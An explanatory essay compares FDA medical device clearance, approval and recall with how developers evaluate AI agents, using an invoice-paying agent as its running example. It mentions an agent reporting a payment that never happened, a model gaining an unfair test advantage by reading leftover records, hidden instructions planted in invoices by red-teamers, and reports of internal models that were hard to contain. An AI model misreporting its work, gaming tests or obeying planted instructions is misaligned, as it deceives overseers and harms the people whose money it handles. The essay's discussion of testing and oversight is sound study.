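# When passing evaluations should not be enough to deploy an AI agent

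## How medical devices are sorted, cleared and recalled, and how AI agents are tested

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps, such as sending payments or changing files, rather than only answering questions. Developers test an agent before deploying it (putting it to real use, where its errors have consequences). These tests, which end in a score or a pass mark, are called evaluations, or "evals". If an agent passes all of its evaluations, may its developer deploy it on that basis alone, or should deployment depend on something more?

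AI agents have little history to draw on. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agent evaluation as a young field that is still changing fast. But medical device regulators have faced much the same question for fifty years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what a manufacturer must show before it may sell a device, allows most devices onto the market on fairly modest evidence, and then has to deal with the ones that go wrong.

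Devices are probably a better guide for AI agents than drugs are. The FDA's device centre oversees 264,670 devices, according to its *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, and they vary too much for any single test to suit them all. Manufacturers also keep changing devices after launch, as software companies do. The consultant Fitzgerald (2026) searched the FDA's databases for *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities* and found 41 new approvals on the strictest route in 2025 and 2,210 supplements, the filings that cover changes to a device already approved. Most devices reach patients without a new clinical trial, because their makers need only show that they resemble something already on sale.

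The comparison between medical devices and AI agents has limits. A device mostly does the same thing each time someone uses it, whereas an agent can handle an input well on one run and badly on the next, and strangers can send it messages meant to mislead it. Harm from an agent can also be harder to notice, since an injured patient usually sees a doctor but a misdirected payment may go unnoticed for months. However, a developer can switch off an agent far more easily than a surgeon can remove an implant.

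### The 1976 law and the three classes

According to the FDA, it first gained the power to approve medical devices before sale through the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Congress had required proof of safety and effectiveness for new drugs in 1962, but no proposal for devices became law in the rest of the 1960s. In October 1969, President Nixon asked Congress for minimum standards for devices, and the health department set up a committee to study the problem under Theodore Cooper, director of the National Heart and Lung Institute.

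The Cooper Committee estimated from the scientific literature that devices had caused 10,000 injuries over ten years, 731 of them fatal. Artificial heart valves, pacemakers and intrauterine contraceptives caused most of the injuries, according to *The FDA*, a book chapter on the agency. The committee's September 1970 report proposed three classes of device. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010), the committee divided the classes by how much regulation each needed: general rules for the first, standards for the second, and the strictest treatment for the third.

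The Dalkon Shield scandal sped up the legislation. About two million American women had used this intrauterine contraceptive before its dangers became widely known, and concern over the injuries fed directly into the hearings that led to the law. Congress set the goal as "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which is a much lower standard than proof. *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026), by the director of the FDA's device centre, still treats that standard as central to the system. A device's class depends on how much control the FDA needs to reach that assurance, so a dangerous device that engineers understand well can be in a lower class than its hazards alone would suggest.

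The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the current classes of medical devices. The classes are risk tiers, or categories of products that must meet the same requirements because they pose similar risk. Class I devices are low-risk, Class II moderate-risk and Class III high-risk. Manufacturers in every class must follow the general controls, which require them to register their factories, list their products, run a quality system and report injuries and malfunctions. A Class II device usually also needs a review before sale, and a Class III device needs full approval. Pacemakers are the FDA's standard example of Class III, along with other devices that sustain life or stay inside the body.

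### Three routes to market

Most manufacturers use 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the governing Act. The manufacturer picks a predicate, an earlier device that is already legally on sale, and argues that its device is substantially equivalent. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the FDA asks whether the difference raises different questions of safety or effectiveness, and whether the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer therefore shows safety and effectiveness only relative to the predicate, so how safe the new device is in absolute terms depends on how safe the predicate was. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device.

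This review also determines a device's class. Under the FDA's guidance document *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device that the agency finds equivalent to its predicate takes the predicate's class and requirements, while one found not equivalent goes into Class III, the strictest class. A product therefore used to be placed in Class III just for being new, even if its risks were mild.

The De Novo route moves devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate out of class III. The manufacturer must show that general controls, with special controls for that type of device where needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Congress created the route in 1997. The chronology in the FDA's *A History of Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States* records that until 2012 a manufacturer had to submit a 510(k) before it could ask for a De Novo classification. Once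 the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate for others.

Class III devices go through premarket approval (PMA). The manufacturer must provide evidence, normally clinical, that the device itself is safe and effective, and similarity to an older product is not enough. For applications received in fiscal year 2023, the average time to a decision was 302 days for PMAs (counted together with the largest kind of PMA supplement) and 127 days for 510(k)s, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

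*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai and Mordaunt, 2021) notes that the FDA "clears" a 510(k), "approves" a PMA and "grants" a De Novo request. For the great majority of these devices, the agency has examined a comparison with a device already on the market. Journalists and manufacturers often call all three "FDA-approved", which suggests that the agency has examined evidence on each device in its own right.

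| Route | Which devices | What the manufacturer must show | The FDA's verb | Authorisations in 2025 | Entries on the AI list, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly Class II | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Clears | 3,238 | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New types of low or moderate risk | That controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Grants | 27 | 40 |
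| PMA | Class III | That the device itself is safe and effective | Approves | 41 | 21 |

The 2025 figures come from Fitzgerald's database search and leave out supplements. In those figures, 510(k)s make up about 98% of the total for the three routes, the same share that Shapiro gave some years earlier. Outright refusal looks rare. Of the 510(k)s that reached the FDA in fiscal year 2025, the agency had decided 1,914 by the end of September and had found only 45 of those not equivalent. About 1,550 were still waiting, though, and they probably include the harder cases. At the earlier stage of review, reviewers also asked for additional information on about two-thirds of the submissions they had examined.

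The last column of the table comes from *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), which counts the entries in the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. In September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, of which 1,230 were in radiology. Although the article's title calls the devices "FDA-approved", only 21 are approved in the strict sense. The FDA compiles the list from public information, so it does not present it as complete. No device on the list used generative AI, the technology behind today's agents. The FDA's experience with AI is therefore mostly with narrow programs that read scans, and lessons for agents have to come mainly from how the system for regulating devices has worked as a whole.

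*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device on the market by December 2025. It found registered prospective trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions for 3. The rest may still have been tested, since a manufacturer can check a scan-reading program against stored images without registering a trial, and a 510(k) involves performance testing. But such checks are much like AI evaluations, because they score a product on a fixed set of cases and give no direct evidence of what happens to people once it is in use.

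### What a recall is

All of the above is premarket evidence, meaning everything known about a product's safety and performance before anyone may sell or deploy it. The 1976 law also gave the FDA powers to use after a device goes on sale, including requiring injury reports and banning the device. In 1990 Congress let the FDA order recalls and required hospitals to report injuries too.

The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as the correction or removal of a marketed product that breaks the law, so a recalled device does not always go back to the seller. A removal takes the device away from where people use it. A correction deals with the problem on the spot, by repair, adjustment, new labelling or inspection. Patients may keep a recalled implant if surgery to remove it would be riskier than leaving it in. A software patch that fixes the fault on the customer's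 own machines would fit the definition of a correction. The agency uses "market withdrawal" for something milder than a recall, where the firm has committed a minor violation or none at all.

The FDA gives each recall a class after it has assessed the hazard:

- Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.
- Class II means that the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that the probability of serious harm is remote.
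- Class III means that harm is unlikely.

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so Class I covers the lowest-risk devices but the most serious recalls.

Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, the agency has rarely needed to compel one. A firm that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report it within ten working days. Recall counts therefore depend on what firms notice and report as well as on what goes wrong, which matters when comparing recall rates between the routes.

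### How developers test an agent

A company might want an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices, 10,000 a day. As each invoice arrives, the agent looks up the purchase order and delivery record, compares the bank details with those on file, and then either sends the money or passes the invoice to the accounts department. It can make routine errors, such as paying twice or mistyping an amount, and expensive ones, such as sending a large sum to a fraudster who has forged a supplier's letterhead.

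To test the agent, the developer writes tasks. A task, as Anthropic uses the term, is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. For the invoice agent, a task is one invoice with its paperwork and the right decision. A collection of tasks that measure the same sort of behaviour is an evaluation suite. Anthropic suggests that a team can start with as few as 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and that the tasks should cover both cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. An agent that never paid anyone would pass a suite made up only of fraudulent invoices. Anthropic learned to include both kinds of case when it taught Claude to search the web, because testing only questions that call for a search would have produced a model that searched for nearly everything.

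The developer then runs each task several times, in what are called trials, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, it succeeds on all *k* trials with probability *p* to the power *k*. At 75% per trial, the chance of three successes in a row is about 42%. Anthropic calls this measure pass^k and recommends it for agents that customers rely on every time. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* trials. It rises with *k* and suits work where somebody can pick the best of several drafts. It would greatly overstate the invoice agent's reliability, because a later success doesn't undo a payment to the wrong account.

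A grader decides whether a trial succeeded. Some graders are ordinary code, which costs little to run and is consistent, but tends to reject good answers its author did not foresee. Others are language models working from a written rubric. These handle open-ended work better, but developers have to check them against human judgement. People are the most trusted graders but the slowest. Whichever kind the developer uses, it helps to check the outcome, meaning the state of the world at the end of the trial, as well as the agent's account of it, because an agent may report that it has paid an invoice when the ledger contains no payment.

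Grading can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. A researcher then found that the grading marked down "96.12" when the expected answer was a longer decimal, that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the test repaired and a less restrictive set-up around the model, the score rose to 95%. Flaws in a test can also favor the model. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left over from previous trials.

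Ordinary test suites mostly contain situations their authors expect. In red-teaming, testers look for other situations by posing as attackers and trying to make the agent misbehave. For the invoice agent, they might submit a bill with one digit of the account number changed, or hide an instruction in the document to skip the agent's checks. Language models can do part of this work. Anthropic, for example, uses auditing agents that hold long adversarial conversations with its models. A red team that finds nothing provides weaker evidence than a high suite score may seem to provide, because the result depends heavily on how inventive the team was and how long it kept trying.

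Finally, someone has to set a pass mark. A developer can require every grader to pass or set a minimum combined score. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations from regression evaluations. Capability evaluations measure what an agent cannot yet do reliably, so scores should start low. Regression evaluations check that it can still do what it used to do, so scores should be nearly 100%. An invoice agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 99.9% of them right will still make about ten mistakes a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of mistakes, which the score doesn't measure. In the practice Anthropic describes, the developer's own teams write the tasks and choose the graders. A device manufacturer also runs its own tests, but it then has to satisfy a reviewer at the FDA.

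It also matters whether the developer tested the finished agent or only the model inside it. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which many products are built, and its maker will publish scores for it in areas such as mathematics and programming. An agent consists of such a model plus a harness, the software that feeds it information, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic points out that a team evaluating an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. The CORE-Bench score changed partly because the harness changed. Permissions matter at least as much for safety. One company might use a model to draft payments for a clerk, while another lets the same model send up to a million dollars without approval. The model's scores would be the same in both cases. Evidence about the finished agent has to come from tests with the tools and permissions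 it will have in use, in an environment close to the real one.

Regulators have not decided how to treat such systems either. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency suggested assessing competency in a way loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify, and monitoring in proportion to risk. It also asked for comments on foundation models and agents.

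There are four competing proposals for the invoice agent. The first is to let it start paying invoices once it passes a demanding enough test suite. The second is to require evidence from real use before approval, so the agent would first have to be shown to work on live invoices under controlled conditions, much as a Class III device has to be shown to work in patients. The third is to release it sooner and rely on postmarket monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence about a product after it is in use. The fourth is mandatory human review, in which a person would have to check or approve the agent's payments before any money left the account.

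## The case for letting test results decide

Even someone who thinks the tests are imperfect could let the invoice agent pay suppliers as soon as it passes them, if they think the other ways of deciding are slower and find no more faults.

Tests are especially useful for finding rare dangers. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is a skilled forgery, and the agent falls for 2% of forgeries. A company that tried the agent on live invoices for 30 days, at 10,000 a day, would receive about 30 forgeries. The agent would have about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of catching them all, so the company could easily miss the problem. A test suite could contain 1,000 forgeries, and the agent would approve about 20 of them. The developer would see every mistake, because it knows the right answers, and no money would leave the account. This assumes that the forgeries in the suite are as good as the ones criminals send.

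Agents also change often. A developer may swap the underlying model, reword the instructions or connect a new tool several times a month, and after each change it can run the whole suite again overnight. A trial in real use is evidence mainly about the version that took part in it. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the consultancy asked the FDA in 2024 whether nightly reruns of a performance test would be enough to catch a cloud provider that changed its model without notice. (Innolitics helps companies get medical software past the FDA, so it has a commercial interest in cheaper evidence.)

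When several products take the same test, buyers and regulators can compare them. Innolitics sees this as an advantage of shared benchmarks, since each manufacturer now tends to use its own test set. A pass mark fixed in advance is also harder to skew than a judgement made in the week of a launch, when the developer's staff have strong reasons to want approval.

Test results can help decide whether to deploy an agent even though no test suite can cover everything the agent will meet. Governments license doctors partly by examinations, which can't cover every patient they will treat. The FDA has taken this comparison further than anyone else in government.

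### The FDA's competency approach

In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked the public 26 questions, with responses due by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA proposed no policy change, did not tell manufacturers what evidence to submit, and left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The law firm Covington wrote in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

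The FDA's reasoning starts from the difficulty of testing generative AI. Reviewers of ordinary software expect a manufacturer to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but with generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (FDA, quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Medical schools and licensing boards face the same difficulty with people, so they test competencies, such as knowledge and judgement, instead of every possible case.

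The idea came from medical journals. The FDA cites Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). According to the agency's summary, two of the recent papers argue that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for the present device rules. They propose regulating it through training, licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. The examination is only one part of that proposal, and newly qualified doctors also spend years working under supervision.

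The FDA calls its version of the examination device benchmarking. It takes place outside the clinic and has ten elements, and a manufacturer would use those that fit its device's purpose and risk. The table is based on Innolitics' account of the elements.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Raising the alarm in time, without sending everyone to hospital |
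| Safety | Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation and hidden instructions, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Deferring to a clinician instead of sounding confident on disputed or outdated points |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, unusual patient groups |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Asking follow-up questions and not settling on a diagnosis too early |
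| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear and humane language that does not encourage blind trust |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Consistent results when testers repeat, reword or reorder the input |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
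| Agentic | Agentic competencies | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, stopping for a person before irreversible steps |

The last row applies only to devices that act through tools, and it fits the invoice agent well. If the bank's server stopped responding halfway through a payment, the agent would have to notice the error and check whether the money had been sent, because trying again might pay the supplier twice. A payment to a new account is also hard to reverse, so a tester would check that the agent stopped for a person to review it. Most of the other rows apply to the agent with little change. Hidden instructions in an invoice test whether the agent stays within scope, and an agent that refers every invoice to the accounts department fails in the same way as a device that sends every patient to hospital.

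In the FDA's view, the manufacturer should fix its methods and pass criteria before such tests, and the graders, including any language model used as one, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the company that made the underlying model. That is stricter than the practice in Anthropic's guide. The agency also lists known weaknesses of public benchmarks: a model may have seen the questions in training, scores may already be near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble real patients. One remedy it raises, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, is for outside bodies to keep test sets that developers cannot see.

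The manufacturer would have to run any test on the finished device, not on the foundation model alone. What surrounds the model can change how it performs, as an agent's harness can, and Wilson Sonsini says the clinic's workflow and the user interface matter too. The agency is considering a voluntary confidential file in which a model's maker could describe it once for use in many applications, but the file would not authorise the model for anything.

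### What comes after the benchmarks

The FDA does not let the examination decide alone, however. It would add a stage of clinical confirmation, for which it lists five methods in order of increasing rigour:

1. In retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on inputs from real patients that it already has.
2. In shadow deployment, the device works alongside a live clinic and records its answers, but nobody treating the patients sees them.
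3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, researchers follow what happens as people use the device.

The device's purpose and its place in a grid of autonomy and potential harm from a wrong output would determine how far up the list a manufacturer must go. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a prospective study might not always be necessary. A low-risk device might need only benchmarks and a run on stored cases, which is close to letting test results decide. A device that can start a dangerous treatment by itself could need evidence close to the clinical evidence for a PMA.

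The second stage is there because a benchmark leaves out the people around the device. Real users misread outputs, skip steps and trust a machine too much or too little, and patients differ between hospitals. Wilson Sonsini points out that for some devices the FDA might assess the clinician and the AI together as a team. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the agency wrote in an earlier request for comments that retrospective testing and static benchmarks give a basic picture of performance but do not effectively predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. That criticism also applies to the first of the five methods. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would further reduce the role of the examination.

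No device has yet gone through this process, since the FDA's list of AI devices includes none that uses generative AI. Innolitics describes one borderline case, a tool from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The tool uses a language model to converse with the user, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol.

### Objections and comments

A test needs a pass mark, and the FDA has not settled on one for AI devices. It suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). These standards could be very different, because a panel can correct its members' mistakes, while the median clinician is by definition no better than half the profession. The agency also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get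 without it, which may be a long wait or nothing at all. The developer of the invoice agent faces the same choice and could compare it with a careful auditor, with an ordinary clerk on a busy day, or with the late payments suppliers would get without it.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, argues that a device's pass criteria should follow from its design requirements, but that the FDA has not explained how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. She would settle that question before discussing risk grids or methods of assessment. She also notes that "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" are essentially new names for what engineers call verification and validation, and that sample sizes will be the hard part, as with other devices. Covington adds that the agency does not say how much evidence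 each level of risk would require.

These objections concern an unfinished plan, and more work could answer them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) raises a deeper objection to the idea of general competency. In its letter of 19 October, the business federation asks the FDA to test whether a device can do specific tasks in its intended use, such as recognising when to escalate, and to record where it is reliable and where it isn't. The Chamber argues that talk of competency would imply that a system has human-like abilities. Its members include device manufacturers and model developers, who might well prefer narrower tests, but the argument has merit regardless of their interests. Examiners can infer a doctor's general competence from a sample of questions because people who answer those questions well usually handle similar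 cases well. Only evidence about language models can show whether the same inference works for them.

The Chamber's letter was one of more than 500 comments the agency received, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that continue to work well, and that in her experience they don't always do so. A licence based on a single examination would do little about that unless someone were required to repeat it.

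There is also a legal difficulty, because American states license doctors while the FDA regulates products. Brigid Bondoc of the law firm Morrison Foerster told Law360 that state laws on the practice of medicine do not necessarily exclude devices, so a state might claim authority over a product that the FDA also regulates. That claim becomes more natural the more closely the FDA models its test on a medical licence. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within the FDA's existing processes, but that the ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new authority.

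### Who decides about general-purpose agents

Outside medicine, the developer of a general-purpose model usually decides whether the model is ready. The largest AI companies have written safety frameworks, in which each company names the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets thresholds, and describes the safeguards it will apply if a model crosses one. The company also chooses the tests and interprets the results. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns help with novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

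This kind of framework is looser than a pass mark. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It said it based this more on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models than on anything it had observed in current ones. That was a cautious reading, but it shows how much depends on the company's judgement. A company can also change the rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision in November.

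The frameworks are mainly about catastrophes, so a model can clear every threshold in them and still pay invoices badly. A company that builds an invoice agent on such a model has to write its own tests of how well the agent pays invoices.

Two state laws give the frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require published frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither law sets a score that a model must reach before release or requires the state to approve the model. However, SB 53 does require large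 developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer would break the law by releasing a model without the safeguards its framework requires for that kind of model. The developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so in California a test result can bind a developer only as far as the developer chooses.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Outside auditors would provide some of the independence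 that the FDA wants from its graders, but none of these steps requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in a test.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

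This report offers some support for testing, because the tests found problems before any customer did. But the companies decide whether to act on the results, and their staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside a laboratory is already deployed, since its errors have real consequences there. A test required only before public release would come too late for it.

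## The case for approval based on evidence from real use

A developer that sets and marks its own tests has a strong reason to want a pass. It earns nothing from an agent it holds back, and much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. If the invoice agent sends a supplier's money to a fraudster, the supplier may wait months for payment, although it neither chose the agent nor saw the test results. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the policy research group AI Now Institute, distinguishes the organisations that buy an AI system from the people they use it on. Competition for buyers gives a developer only a weak reason to protect anyone else. Supporters of outside approval conclude that someone with no stake in the launch should decide whether a high-risk agent is deployed, and that the developer should have to prove its case.

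Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for licensing advanced AI, begins with a drug that passed its maker's tests. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, and then shipped 633 crates of it. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors reported deaths. Massengill's tests may have been accurate, but the company was free to choose what to test for. In 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before a company could sell a new drug.

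Requiring companies to prove safety also produced knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the AI Now project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. AI developers likewise have little reason to pay for studies that might embarrass them. The AI Now Institute thinks a regulator has most influence before a product goes on sale, when the company can't earn anything from it without the regulator's approval. After launch, a rich company can treat fines as a running cost.

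### What the evidence would look like

For the invoice agent, the developer could begin with a shadow run on a company's real invoices, while clerks keep making the payments. A month would give 300,000 decisions to compare with the clerks', and the outside body could investigate every large disagreement to find out whether the agent or the clerk was wrong. The agent might then pay real invoices below a small limit at two or three companies. This stage could reveal problems that depend on how people respond to the agent, such as suppliers who resubmit a rejected invoice until it goes through, or clerks who stop reading the agent's queries because there are too many. The developer would still need a test suite for rare dangers such as skilled forgeries.

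The outside body would also have to look at the company using the agent. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, argues that capability, meaning what an agent can do under test, is only one part of readiness for production. He proposes an index built from four scores out of 100:

- Evaluation covers the agent's behaviour in tests.
- Context covers the quality of its instructions, tool descriptions and guardrails.
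- Compliance covers evidence that it meets the rules that apply to it.
- Governance covers whether someone owns the agent, monitors it and can roll it back.

The index is a geometric mean, so one bad score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. An invoice agent whose first three scores are 95, 90 and 90, and whose governance score is 20, would have an ordinary average of 74 but an index of about 63. Some faults, such as a breach of the limits on tool use, also cap the index below the level needed for release, whatever the other scores are.

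The distinction between capability and readiness seems right. A company that cannot say who would switch the agent off at three in the morning should not deploy it, however well it scores. The evidence for the index is weaker. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates the index, and he validated it by checking whether low scores correlated with failures on unseen traps in the same software. Those traps are also tests, so the study cannot show that an agent with a high index will work safely in a real accounts department.

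### Who would decide, and when

Salvador modelled his scheme mainly on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It has four steps:

1. A firm that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies to a regulator for permission. It describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects, and the two sides agree on safety and security measures.
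2. While the regulator monitors the training, it writes a list of requirements for legal deployment. For each requirement, the firm plans an experiment to show that the model meets it.
3. After training come the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions of legal use and the firm's continuing duties.

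The regulator can stop the firm from training the model at the first step and from deploying it at the last. Because the regulator is involved from the start, it has some chance of noticing a model that the firm is using inside its own laboratory. Salvador still counts unauthorised internal use among the scheme's five main challenges, along with writing a complete list of requirements and finding an experiment that reliably shows that each one is met.

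Salvador cites American commercial aviation as evidence that such a system can work, counting two deaths since 2010. His count leaves out the 346 people killed in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Approval by an outside body adds much less if the applicant's staff do most of the checking.

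Salvador's regulator would judge a model, mostly by experiment. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval works best for the finished application, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a stated purpose. It doubts that anyone could list a foundation model's possible harms in advance. The developer would have to show benefits as well as safety, so that the regulator could weigh them against the risks. If the regulator refused approval, the application would stay off the market. The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency for AI. It notes that doctors and insurers can refuse a drug even after the FDA has approved it. A bank could likewise refuse the invoice agent after its approval.

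Regulators approve a drug for a specific condition, and an agent could likewise be approved separately for each use. This would largely answer critics of approval, who point out that, unlike a drug, the same agent can do jobs as different as paying invoices and negotiating contracts. Software can even enforce an approved use better than a drug label can. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but a payment system can reject every transfer above $5,000 or to a new account.

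*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) goes further and proposes that regulators limit, for each field of use, how independently an agent operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Developers would measure these traits from the model's internal activity, though the method still needs testing. None of this helps much with an agent sold to do anything a person can do on a computer. A regulator could not examine every use, and a single approval for all uses would again have to cover harms that nobody can list.

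Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) deals with the conditions under which approval regulation works. (Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs.) They define it as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The government decides before the product is on sale, and without a licence the firm cannot sell it. They find four respects in which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general models, fits this pattern badly:

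- The product is hard to define.
- The uncertainty about possible harms goes so deep that nobody can put sensible probabilities on them, which makes it hard to know what experiments to require.
- The risks may spread beyond the people who use the product. A stolen model, for example, could do damage far away while the regulator was still deciding.
- Several organisations share the work of building and deploying a system, so it may be unclear who should hold the licence.

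They conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, but that better testing and experience with other kinds of AI rules could remove some of the difficulties.

The invoice agent meets these criteria much better than the model inside it does. A regulator could define it by its tools, permissions and model version. Its main harms are misdirected payments, which accountants can count, and a company can keep it away from other systems while the regulator decides. Only responsibility remains hard to assign, because the model's maker, the agent's developer and the company using it might each blame the others for a failure.

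### Which FDA to copy

People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually have drugs in mind, but the FDA regulates devices much more loosely. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal), Kim (2026) argues that device regulation is too weak even for the AI products it already covers, nearly all of which reached the market through 510(k) clearance. This clearance requires a finding of substantial equivalence to an earlier device, which Kim considers incompatible with machine learning because Congress designed the device rules for physical objects and a trained model consists of statistical relationships. He also criticises the FDA for moving scrutiny from before sale to after it, because he thinks the agency has a poor record of monitoring products and intervening in time. He considers three remedies: reforming the device rules gradually, regulating medical AI as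 a drug, and creating a new centre to evaluate it.

Kim overstates his case when he describes the 510(k) route as designed to eliminate testing for safety and efficacy, since manufacturers do submit performance tests. But his criticism matters for agents, because requiring approval achieves little if the regulator's main evidence is that a product resembles an earlier one. Treating AI as a drug would bring back trials in patients, but it would also apply rules made for a fixed chemical to software that changes every few weeks, and the delay would be a drawback. Whether stricter evidence has led to fewer recalls is a separate question.

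### Bills before Congress

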